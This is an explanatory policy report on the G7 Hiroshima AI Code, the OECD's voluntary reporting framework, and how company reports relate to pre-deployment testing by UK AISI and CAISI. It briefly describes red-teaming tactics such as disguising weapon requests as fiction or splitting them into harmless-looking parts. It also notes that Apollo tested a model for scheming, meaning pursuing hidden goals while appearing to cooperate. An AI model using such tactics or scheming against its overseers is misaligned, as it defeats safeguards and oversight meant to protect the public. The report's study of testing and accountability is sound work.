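# Company reports under the G7 Hiroshima AI Code of Conduct and government testing of AI models

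## The Hiroshima Code, the OECD and the institutes that test AI models

The Hiroshima AI Process is an effort by the Group of Seven (G7) to agree on how organisations should build and release advanced AI. The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the European Union also takes part. In 2023 the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers ("the Code"). Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a website where companies publish answers to a standard questionnaire about how they follow the Code.

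Over the same years, several governments set up public bodies that run their own tests on AI models, often before the public can use the models. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). People outside an AI company can now learn something about the safety of its models from two official sources, the company's own published answers and a government's tests.

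### From Hiroshima to Trento

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. They told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and to hold discussions by the end of the year. They suggested governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics, but not testing.

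The OECD was involved from the start. The G7 leaders wanted an early stocktaking of what generative AI might bring, and the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* provided it, based on a questionnaire to G7 members. On 7 September 2023 the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2023) met online and endorsed that report, along with further work towards international principles.

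The main texts, a set of Guiding Principles and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, followed on 30 October 2023. The eight-page Code builds on the principles and sets out in more detail what developers should do. In a statement the same day, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed both texts, called on developers to commit to applying the Code, and told ministers to include the work in a wider policy package by the end of the year. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, ministers endorsed this "Comprehensive Policy Framework" on 1 December 2023. *Documents of Achievement*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the Code and the Guiding Principles as the framework's major components. By then the title of the principles had changed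 to cover "all AI actors" rather than just organisations developing advanced AI, but the Code was still addressed to developers.

Nobody can tell who is following a voluntary code unless someone monitors it. The G7 governments saw this problem when they wrote the Code, and in its preamble they undertook to develop proposals for monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD and others, that would help organisations "stay accountable". On 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the ministers of the G7 (2024) issued what became known as the Trento Declaration. In it they planned, "with the support of the OECD", mechanisms to monitor how organisations that voluntarily commit to the Code apply it. According to an annex, the aims were to foster accountability and to understand the Code's impact and effectiveness.

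The G7's Digital and Tech Working Group, acting in line with the declaration, then formally asked the OECD to identify and develop such monitoring mechanisms, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). G7 leaders reaffirmed the plan at their Apulia summit in June 2024, by which point it was for a "reporting framework". Monitoring could have meant that someone outside the company examines its conduct, but under a reporting framework the company describes its own conduct and the G7 treats that description as the monitoring.

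The OECD drafted the questions with help from businesses, academics and civil society groups, and piloted them between 9 July and 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part: developers of advanced AI, global technology companies, start-ups, research bodies, and firms that sell compliance and auditing services. The UK government's list of those countries includes neither France nor Italy, although Italy held the G7 presidency at the time. After the pilot, the OECD planned to map other AI reporting schemes to prevent duplication, shorten the text where it could, build an online form, and propose a brand to identify participating organisations. The published plan addresses duplication between questionnaires but doesn't mention overlap with government tests.

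### What the OECD is

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. It mostly does research, compiles statistics, runs peer reviews and drafts common standards, on subjects from tax to education. The OECD's *Members and partners* lists 38 member countries, each with an ambassador on the governing Council. The OECD also supplies data, analysis and standards to the G7, which is how it got this job.

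The OECD had also worked on AI policy before the Code. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments, and the G7 presents the Code as building on its principles.

None of this gives the OECD power over a company. The strongest instrument its Council can adopt is a Decision, which by the OECD's own account is legally binding on all members except those that abstain when it is adopted. A Recommendation is not legally binding, though the countries that adhere to it are expected to do their best to follow it. Both are addressed to states. The Code is a G7 text and is not part of the OECD's legal system. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the page that introduces the scheme, says that organisations "are invited to report". The OECD cannot make a developer report, and it has no authority to enter offices, demand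 documents or fine anyone for a false answer.

### The Code's eleven actions

The Code consists of a preamble and 11 actions. In shortened form, organisations should:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, before release and after it;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse once a system is in use, and deal with them;
3. report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fall short, and what uses are appropriate;
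4. share information and report incidents, among developers and with governments, civil society and academia;
5. adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management;
6. invest in security, including physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders;
7. give users ways to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where this is technically feasible;
8. prioritise research on risks and on ways to reduce them;
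9. prioritise AI systems that address great challenges such as climate, health and education;
10. help develop international technical standards, and use them where appropriate;
11. manage the quality of the data that goes into their systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The list is broad, and much of it concerns how an organisation runs itself. No test of a model could show whether a company trains its staff in risk management or has a programme against insider threats. The actions also leave organisations considerable discretion. Organisations should follow them in line with a "risk-based approach", and phrases such as "as appropriate" recur throughout. The G7 calls the list non-exhaustive and the document a living one, and it accepts that jurisdictions may implement the actions differently.

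Under action 1, the G7 wants organisations to use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", combining methods such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and to act on the risks they find. The testing should take place in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". Developers should also document their datasets, processes and decisions well enough for the testing to be traceable, and keep the technical documentation up to date.

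Seven kinds of risk deserve attention "as appropriate". The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the second is offensive cyber capability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The third is danger to health and safety, including the control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure. The fourth is models that copy themselves or train other models. The fifth is harm to individuals and communities, such as bias and breaches of privacy, and the sixth is threats to democratic values, including disinformation. The seventh is a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a city or a whole field of activity.

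For a voluntary text from 2023, the Code is fairly specific about what to test for, but much less specific about who should do the testing. External testers have to be "independent", but the Code doesn't define the word, so a university group, a paid contractor and a government laboratory could all qualify. It also doesn't specify how much access testers need, how long the work should last, whether testers may publish, or what result should delay a release. A company that hired a small firm for a few days and one that opened its model to a government institute for a month could both truthfully say they use external testing.

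The Code does not mention testing by governments. Under action 4, organisations should share information with public authorities "as appropriate", while safeguarding intellectual property. This information can include evaluation reports and findings about dangerous capabilities. The Code also refers to governments as developing more detailed rules in future and as having human rights obligations. Its wording on independent external testing would cover a test by a government institute, but a developer can satisfy it without involving one.

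The dates probably explain much of this omission. When the G7 published the Code, neither institute existed yet under any of its names. In their statement of 30 October, the G7 leaders looked forward to the AI Safety Summit in Britain on 1 and 2 November, and both institutes were created around the time of that summit.

### The institutes

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in spring 2023 to study the most capable AI models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched it as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studies what advanced models can do, how dangerous those capabilities might be and how well the models' safeguards work, and it informs government and the public. It is a research body, not a regulator. It does not license models, and it needs the companies'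 consent to access unreleased ones. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials, and put the emphasis on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime.

The American body has a similar history. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Department of Commerce agency best known for measurement science, with no general regulatory role. In June 2025, under the Trump administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under its new mandate, CAISI is the US government's main contact for companies that want their systems tested. It is also tasked with making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating capabilities relevant to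 national security, assessing foreign AI systems and helping to develop voluntary standards.

Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the same ten members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also dropping "safety" from this title, with Britain as coordinator. Members compare methods and run joint testing exercises, but the network does not approve models. The EU takes part through its AI Office, which, unlike the British and American institutes, has regulatory duties under the EU's AI Act. Germany and Italy, both G7 members, take part only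 through the EU.

### Four terms, and the question

Red-teaming, the method the G7 gives as its example under action 1, takes its name from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. To red-team an AI model, a tester might disguise a request for help with a weapon as fiction, split it into harmless-looking parts, or write software that tries thousands of phrasings. These attacks can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, since a better attacker or another week of work might have succeeded where the tester failed.

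Safeguards are measures that block or detect harmful use of a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, use separate programs to screen inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. Testers can measure what a model is able to do with the safeguards off, and how hard it is for a user to access that ability when they are on.

A system card is a document that a developer writes and publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities and limits and the tests done on it. Developers usually use system cards to meet action 3 of the Code, which says organisations should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of their evaluations and the results of red-teaming. When a system card includes an outside tester's findings, readers often see only the developer's summary of them.

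In pre-deployment testing, people outside the developer's staff test a model before the developer releases it. In what follows, these testers work for an institute. Testing at this stage is useful because the company can still repair a safeguard, limit access or postpone the launch. The timing also makes the work difficult, because the testers need access to a commercially secret model, often have little time, and may be testing a version that differs from the one the public gets.

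Company reports on the OECD's website and tests by government institutes are both relevant to whether companies are handling advanced AI responsibly. Both take effort from everyone involved, so companies and governments may be tempted to rely on only one. It therefore matters whether reports under the Code duplicate government tests, complement them or substitute for them.

- They duplicate each other if they give the same information, so that one could be dropped without loss.
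- They complement each other weakly if they cover different ground, and strongly if each makes the other more useful.
- One substitutes for the other if people use it in the other's place, whether or not it gives the same information.

The last definition concerns use, so it can apply even when the first does not. A minister who accepts a company's questionnaire as a reason not to have its model tested has substituted the questionnaire for the test, even if it contains nothing that the test would have found.

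## How the reporting framework works

The questionnaire began as a draft that 20 organisations tested in a 2024 pilot. The UK government says the pilot started on 9 July, but G7 ministers later gave the date as 19 July, in a statement included in *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group. G7 members received the results on 18 September. By the end of the year they had agreed on the questions and the basic rules for running the scheme, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a handbook from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations considering taking part.

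### The first round

The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025. It invited organisations to send their first reports by 15 April and accepted reports at any time after that. Thirteen companies had pledged to take part by launch day, six of them American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven Japanese. According to the dates in the OECD's catalogue, twelve of the thirteen reported in April 2025, five of them up to eight days late. Amazon's report is dated 31 October. The late companies faced no visible consequences. The first batch contained 19 reports, and there were 25 by the end of the year.

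Organisations fill in an online form. The OECD also provided a Word copy for them to circulate internally. It estimated that the first version would take three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation could gather the information. Whoever submits the form confirms that the answers are accurate and truthful to the best of their knowledge. The OECD then publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name.

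Everything in the reports becomes public, so organisations have to leave out confidential and proprietary information. A developer can say that a government institute tested its model, but it must leave out any findings that are confidential.

### The questions in version 1

The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. Version 2.0, which replaced it in May 2026, keeps the sections but has 31 numbered questions.

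| Section | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 6 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 8 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 6 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 5 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Research and investment in safety and in reducing societal risks | 4 | 2 |
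| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 39 | 31 |

The question totals understate the work of answering in both versions because many questions have several parts. In version 1, for example, question 2g, on information security, covers cybersecurity policy, protection of trade secrets and unreleased models, handling of vulnerabilities, insider threats, and how often reviews take place.

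Three of the version 1 questions come closest to the institutes' work. In question 1c, the OECD asks how the organisation tests a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", with red-teaming as the example. In question 1f, it asks whether and how the organisation uses "external independent expertise" to identify, assess and evaluate risks. In question 3b, it asks how the organisation shares "the outcome of evaluations of risks and impacts" with others, including governments, civil society, academia and other organisations.

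That list contains the questionnaire's only mention of governments. None of the 39 questions names UK AISI, CAISI or any other government institute, and none is about whether a government has tested the organisation's models. A company with a long-standing testing agreement could therefore have given complete answers without revealing it. Some of this information still appears in the reports. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, mentions work with the American and British institutes in its answer to 1c. But because the OECD didn't ask about government testing, a 2025 report that doesn't mention it is not evidence that no institute tested the company's models.

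Other questions concern what happens after a test. Under 2b, organisations explain how testing affects what they do about identified risks. Under 3a, they state whether their public documentation includes the results of red-teaming or other testing before release. An organisation could answer these questions by explaining how a test result changed a product, or it could write only that testing informs its decisions.

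The OECD set no page limit and left most answers as free text. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that the first 24 reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Companies had told the OECD that they weren't sure whether to describe the whole organisation or particular AI systems, or whether to write as developers or as deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use). Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or did something else. The open format let very different organisations take part but made their answers hard to compare, even though allowing comparison was one of the reports' main purposes.

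### Who may report, and what the OECD checks

An organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD member country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative), or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. The OECD's published rules for version 1 require participants to answer all the questions and to complete the framework again at least every 12 months. The OECD may request further submissions between reporting periods, and may request supporting information that it won't publish.

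The OECD's Secretariat (its permanent staff) checks that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered every question, and that its links and other supporting materials are accessible. The check for completeness is loose, as Bogen and colleagues found that several organisations had marked multiple questions "not applicable". The Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", so a report could pass all these checks even if it described a test that the company had never run.

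Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire appear under the HAIP Brand (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process), a display of their names, logos and reports on the OECD's website. Because a logo there could look like a seal of approval, the OECD states that listing is neither "an endorsement of the organization's practices or the AI systems it develops or uses" nor "a certification of compliance" with the Code. In a broader disclaimer in the current catalogue, the OECD says that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the content of reports before it publishes them, and that the organisations alone are responsible for their accuracy.

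The OECD may remove an organisation from the HAIP Brand page on any of four grounds:

- the organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has not completed the questionnaire for over a year;
- it does not respond in time to a request for a further submission;
- it acted out of line with its report, or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

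The OECD published the same rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, so they seem to have remained in place after the first questionnaire.

Only the last ground for removal gives an organisation a reason to worry about a false report. A developer could lose its place on the page if it described a testing policy and then released a model without following it, or if it knowingly gave false information, though apparently not if it made an honest mistake. Because the Secretariat doesn't examine the substance of reports, somebody else would have to notice the problem, perhaps an employee, a journalist or an institute that had tested the model. The published rules contain no procedure for bringing or deciding such a complaint, and the penalty is mild. Both are reasons to strengthen verification, as Bogen and colleagues recommend.

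The 12-month rule is easier to apply, because anyone can check the dates. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, nine had no newer report in the catalogue by late November 2026, more than a year after their last one. They include Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, as well as TELUS Digital, whose parent company did report again. Several others updated late, including OpenAI, whose first report was for the second quarter of 2025 and whose next was for the third quarter of 2026. The change of questionnaire may explain some of the missing and late reports. In March 2026 the OECD announced in its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* that version 2.0 would be available shortly, so organisations due to report in April had a good reason to wait.

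All 25 of the original reports were still in the catalogue in late November 2026, and no removal is visible. The OECD could still have removed an organisation, because the rule applies to the page of names and logos, and a logo could be taken down while the report was kept as a record. In its publicity, the OECD also describes the annual update more gently than in its rules, saying that organisations are "invited" to provide one. It seems to prefer keeping late organisations in the scheme to enforcing the deadline, which is understandable because they can leave at any time.

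### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers in Paris, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). The revision's main aim was to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms. The OECD said the revision extended the framework beyond large model developers to organisations that build on AI models or use them.

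The most obvious change is that organisations now mostly tick boxes and add short descriptions instead of writing free text. This should make the reports much easier to compare, since a reader can count how many organisations ticked the same box. It also makes some answers less informative. For example, a tick next to "internal red teaming" doesn't show whether a company has two people doing it or two hundred.

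Organisations first identify themselves as model developers, application developers (who build products or services around AI models), deployers, or a combination of these. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* recommends which roles should answer each question. Of the 31 questions, 21 are recommended for all three roles, so a hospital that uses a chatbot would answer most of the same questions as the company that trained the underlying model. Only one question, on the sources of training data, is recommended for model developers alone.

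Most questions also have a field for the tools and metrics the organisation uses. Organisations can pick these from the OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, an online directory, or propose additions to it. If enough organisations fill in these fields, the reports could show which evaluation methods are common and which are used by only one company.

Version 2.0 also covers AI agents, which version 1 doesn't mention. Agents are systems that can plan and act with some autonomy, for example by using other software. In question 14, organisations state whether they develop or deploy agents and, if so, which controls they apply. The options include limits on what an agent may do, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, logs of the agent's actions, and "not currently implemented". Under question 2, organisations can tick boxes for identifying risks specific to agents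 and risks from several agents interacting. Those that tick the second box have to explain how they assess or monitor this. Question 13 includes emergency controls, such as the ability to interrupt an agent partway through a series of actions. Question 14 has no box for explaining how well the controls work, but an organisation could do so in its general description of risk management under 7A.

Some of the new material comes from other voluntary commitments. For instance, the questions on testing models in less widely used languages and on publishing statistics on how people use AI reflect commitments that companies made in New Delhi. Question 1A, on the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable", refers to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul. A developer that has signed several of these pledges can therefore cover parts of each in one report.

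For readers mainly interested in testing, the new version is better in some ways and worse in others. It has no direct replacement for the old question 1c, in which developers had to describe in their own words how they test a model before it leaves development. A list of boxes under question 2 now covers much of that material. But question 2A is more direct than anything in version 1. Organisations must briefly describe how they decide to deploy a model or system, including who has the authority, what evidence that person needs and which safeguards must be in place. The OECD gives independent external testing as an example of such evidence. A careful answer would show whether a bad test result can stop a release.

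### What version 2.0 covers about the institutes

Version 2.0 does include a question about government institutes. In the list under question 2, organisations can tick "independent third-party red teaming", and the follow-up is: "Are any national AI safety / security institutes of the AISI network involved?" The answer is yes or no. (This is the international network of institutes, under its old name.)

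This is a real improvement on version 1, but a yes still reveals very little. The organisation doesn't have to identify the institute or the model, or explain what access the testers had, how long they worked, what they found or what changed as a result. The testing may also have happened only after deployment, because question 2 covers practices "both before and after deployment". A developer that gave an institute one model out of five, months after its release, could truthfully give the same answer as one that submits every major model before launch.

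A "no" can also be ambiguous. The OECD's footnote defines red-teaming as imitating an adversary's attack on an enterprise's security. Some institute work fits this definition poorly. For example, measuring how much a model knows about biological weapons doesn't involve imitating an attack. A company that had taken part only in tests of that kind might reasonably leave the red-teaming box empty. It's unclear whether the company would then have to answer the question about institutes, because that question appears twice in the Word version, as a follow-up to the red-teaming box and on its own at the end of the list.

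AI safety institutes come up in two other questions. Question 6 is about working with others on risks that could have broad and cascading effects, and one of its options groups "public authorities / regulators / AI safety institutes" with other public bodies. Question 16 is about sharing evaluation results. One box there covers direct engagement with AI safety institutes, civil society or academic partners, so an organisation that only works with a university would tick the same box as one that gives its results to UK AISI. Respondents can name the recipients in the text field under the question.

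### Pledges and reports in 2026

More than 50 organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0 when it was launched. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications puts the number at 57. The OECD named Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them, along with many French companies. It also named a few organisations that are unexpected in a scheme for advanced AI developers, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

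By late November 2026 the catalogue contained 35 reports from that year. The OECD doesn't label them by version, but all are dated after the launch, so they presumably use version 2.0, though a few may have been started on the pilot form. Only about 20 of the organisations that pledged had submitted one of these reports. The rest came from organisations that weren't on the OECD's list of pledges, so the list was a poor guide to who would take part.

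Among companies that build large AI models of their own, the record looks like this:

- OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere have 2026 reports.
- Google probably has one too. One American entry in the catalogue has no name, and so does one from 2025, which must be Google's because Google is the only company on the Japanese ministry's list of the first 25 reporters that is otherwise missing.
- Amazon pledged but has no report newer than October 2025.
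- Mistral AI pledged but has never reported.
- Meta and xAI do not appear by name in either year, and neither does any Chinese company.

At most a handful of the 35 reports come from companies whose models an institute would be likely to test before release. The OECD has broadened participation, and ten of the 2026 reports are from France, which had none in the first round. But most of the newcomers use or adapt AI models that others have built. Their reports may well be useful to customers, but there is usually no government test to compare them with.

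Of the 35 reports, 31 have the same publication date, 2 October 2026, although the catalogue assigns 16 of them to the second quarter. The OECD seems to have released them as a batch. If so, an organisation that filed in June waited about three months for its report to appear, and its description of current practice could have been out of date by then.

The OECD plans to analyse the new reports together and set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for inclusion. Its review of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered the 20 reports received by mid-2025 and came out that September, about five months after the first deadline. The second review does not appear to be out yet, and at the same pace it would arrive in early 2027. Until then, finding out how many companies answered yes to the question about institutes means counting the answers in the individual reports.

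## What the first published reports contain

The reports that organisations filed in 2025 are the only ones researchers have so far studied as a group. The shortest, from Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, is nine pages long, and the longest, from Microsoft, is 60. Version 1 of the questionnaire has no question about government testing, so the reports contain only what each company volunteered about the institutes.

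### Who reported

Published counts of first-round reports range from 19 to 25, mostly because organisations kept joining. The OECD published the first 19 reports around the end of April 2025. Its list of names in *A milestone in international AI transparency* has 20 entries, but Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, appears twice. A 20th report was online by late June, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, a University of Tokyo working paper by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025). The OECD analysed those 20 in the review it published in September.

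By late November, 24 organisations had reported. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists them all by name. The five that had joined since April were Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA (Japan), Milestone (Denmark) and TELUS Digital (Canada). One more organisation reported before the end of the year, and the civil society group CAIDP still counted 25 on 4 May 2026. The OECD states on its current page for the framework that its 2025 review analysed 25 reports. That seems to be a mistake, since the OECD gives the number as 20 in the review's abstract.

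The group of 24 is the most useful one to break down, because Bogen and colleagues published each organisation's country, size and page count.

| Country | Reports | Length in pages |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 10 to 18 |
| United States | 7 | 10 to 60 |
| Canada | 2 | 23 and 43 |
| Germany | 2 | 9 and 27 |
| Denmark | 1 | 18 |
| Israel | 1 | 12 |
| Romania | 1 | 22 |
| South Korea | 1 | 14 |

Eighteen of the 24 reporting organizations have at least 250 employees, three have between 50 and 249, and three have fewer than ten. Their reports total 500 pages, and half of them are 17 pages or shorter.

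Length is a poor guide to how much a report matters. TELUS Digital's report is the second longest, at 43 pages, although the company marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote more than any of the nine Japanese companies. Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models, filed ten pages, and the OECD's questions take up a good part of them.

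None of the 24 organisations is based in Britain, France or Italy, although all three countries belong to the G7. Seventeen organisations sat on the task force that advised on the framework, and Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them reported. Meta, Mistral AI and the American data company Databricks all helped to design the framework but did not report. Of the 24 that did, probably only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) build the kind of model that an institute would want to test before release.

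### Two developers on the same questions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both worked with the British and American institutes. Their 2025 reports are nearly opposite in style.

Anthropic (2025) answered 33 of the 39 questions with little more than directions to another page, usually a section of its Transparency Hub, the part of Anthropic's website that describes how it meets its voluntary commitments. Only three answers stand on their own. One is the word "yes", one describes staff training, and one explains how Anthropic lets users know that they are talking to an AI system. The other three combine a link with a sentence or two of substance, such as a mention of Anthropic's signed agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on sharing information about threats.

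OpenAI mostly answered in the text of its 30-page report, though it added many links for further detail. The first two sections of the questionnaire, on risk and security, show the contrast.

| Question in version 1 | Anthropic's answer | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. How the organisation classifies risks | Link | Two capability thresholds and eight areas of concern |
| 1c. How it tests models before they leave development | Link | Human and automated red-teaming, with outside testers named |
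| 1d. Whether it uses incident reports to identify risks | Yes | Yes |
| 1f. Whether and how it uses outside experts | Link | Yes, with a reference back to 1c |
| 1h. How it works with others on risks | Link | Several programmes, including agreements with both institutes |
| 2b. How test results affect its actions | Link | A general description, with no specific case |
| 2c. When it tests in secure environments | Link | Three situations, with the access controls that apply |

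The text of Anthropic's report contains no information about government testing and doesn't name an institute or any other outside tester. Readers have to look under "Internal and External Risk Assessments" on the Hub to learn that the company has let a government examine a model.

OpenAI discloses more. In its answer to 1c, it writes that it has worked with the US and UK institutes, and with METR and Apollo, two independent groups that test AI models, to "add an additional layer of validation for key risks". In its answer to 1h, it adds that it signed voluntary agreements with both institutes in August 2024, covering research, testing and evaluation. It also says that it considers outside results when it reviews a model.

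But OpenAI gives more information about its private testers than about the government ones. It says that Apollo tested o1 for scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate) and that METR tested it on autonomy and AI research tasks, and it links to the system card with their findings. It doesn't say which models the government institutes tested, what they looked for, what they found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Confidentiality may be part of the reason, as OpenAI writes that it publishes outside findings only "where possible and relevant".

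The most detailed passage in OpenAI's answer is about individual outside testers. Before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They had access to successive versions of the model for several months. These numbers measure how much work went into the testing, but not how often the testers made the model misbehave, or how often they still could after OpenAI's fixes.

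Anthropic's method isn't necessarily evasive, since it has signed several sets of commitments with overlapping contents, and a single page for all of them saves work and reduces the risk of contradictory statements. The linked text can also be more specific than an answer written for the OECD. On the Hub, for example, Anthropic explains that outside evaluators now use its models through an API (a connection through which software sends requests to a model), with settings that prevent the content from being stored where they are eligible for this. Readers learn more from this about what outside testers can do than from OpenAI's answer to 2c, which is mostly about OpenAI's own secure environments.

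About a third of the 24 organisations relied heavily on outside links, and Anthropic was an extreme case. Some used links to add detail, while others used them in place of an answer. This makes it harder for readers to compare companies or to look back later at what they reported. Bogen and colleagues recommend answering directly in the form, even if that means copying text from an existing page.

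### How a linked answer can change

The OECD asks in part of question 2g, on information security, whether the organisation has a programme to detect insider threats, such as employees who might steal a model. Anthropic replied in April 2025 by pointing to a section of the Hub called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards".

The version of the Hub that Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026 has no section with that title. The closest match, "Cybersecurity Safeguards", covers a scheme for verifying cybersecurity professionals who want fuller access to some models, a product that scans software for flaws, checks on suppliers, and several other measures. It doesn't mention insider threats, so readers who follow the link today won't find an answer to the yes-or-no question.

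This is not evidence that Anthropic ended its insider threat programme, if it had one. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic mentions two-party controls on access to its models, which would make theft by an insider harder. But readers can no longer tell from the link what Anthropic was claiming in April 2025.

The passage about outside testers must also have changed since Anthropic filed its report in April 2025, because it now names CAISI, which only received that name in June. The current version lists UK AISI, CAISI and METR among the organisations that have tested Anthropic's models. It omits which models they tested, the dates and the findings, so on this point the Hub has roughly the same gaps as OpenAI's report.

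Anthropic's report cites 14 sections of this page by title, and five of them now have different titles. The page also now includes policies that didn't exist when Anthropic filed, such as a compliance framework from December 2025 and a February 2026 revision of its main safety policy. A report dated April 2025 therefore refers readers to a description of the company in mid-2026. The newer information is probably more useful to someone choosing a supplier today, but it's much less useful for checking whether Anthropic kept to what it reported, which is one of the things the OECD's rules on removal cover.

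Anthropic keeps archived copies of the Hub for each half-year, beginning with January to June 2025, so a reader may be able to recover the old text. But the report links to the live page, and a reader would have to know that the text had changed to look for the older version. The OECD could prevent this problem by storing a copy of every linked page on the day it publishes a report.

### A company that mostly uses AI

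Much of the questionnaire suits a model developer better than a business that applies AI in its services. KDDI, a large Japanese telecoms operator, filed a 17-page report, and its representative Koichi Takagi describes in the *Handbook* how the company wrote it. Staff gave the OECD's questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. People then checked the drafts, consulted colleagues elsewhere in the company and got executives' approval. Takagi recommends the method partly because a draft based on public sources is unlikely to reveal anything confidential.

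Because KDDI had software collect and rephrase public material, the draft could contain few facts that weren't already public. The report may still be useful, because it puts scattered statements in one place with executives' backing. But the result is much the same as with Anthropic's report, which referred readers to the company's public documents.

According to Bogen and colleagues, the telecoms and IT services companies in the first round wrote similar reports. These companies were thorough and methodical, and they treated AI as one more subject for their existing risk management, alongside ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews. They had little to report about the dangers of the most capable models. This is reasonable, because a telecoms company that builds a customer service assistant on another firm's model has to worry about privacy and wrong answers, and it will rarely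 have a new model for an institute to test.

### Three studies of the first round

Researchers have drawn general conclusions from these reports in three main studies, each with a different kind of evidence.

The OECD summarised the first 20 reports under the seven headings of the questionnaire, without checking whether organisations did what they described.

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports available to them. They also ran a survey that received 110 responses and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, people from civil society, and staff of major AI developers and deployers. Unlike the OECD, they wanted to hear from people who had not filed a report. They found survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. This convenience sample is useful for collecting opinions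 and complaints but can't show how common they are among AI companies.

The Brookings Institution published the study and discloses that it receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which filed reports. Joshua Meltzer, one of the authors, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. The study shows no obvious favouritism, since it is more critical of large developers than of most other participants.

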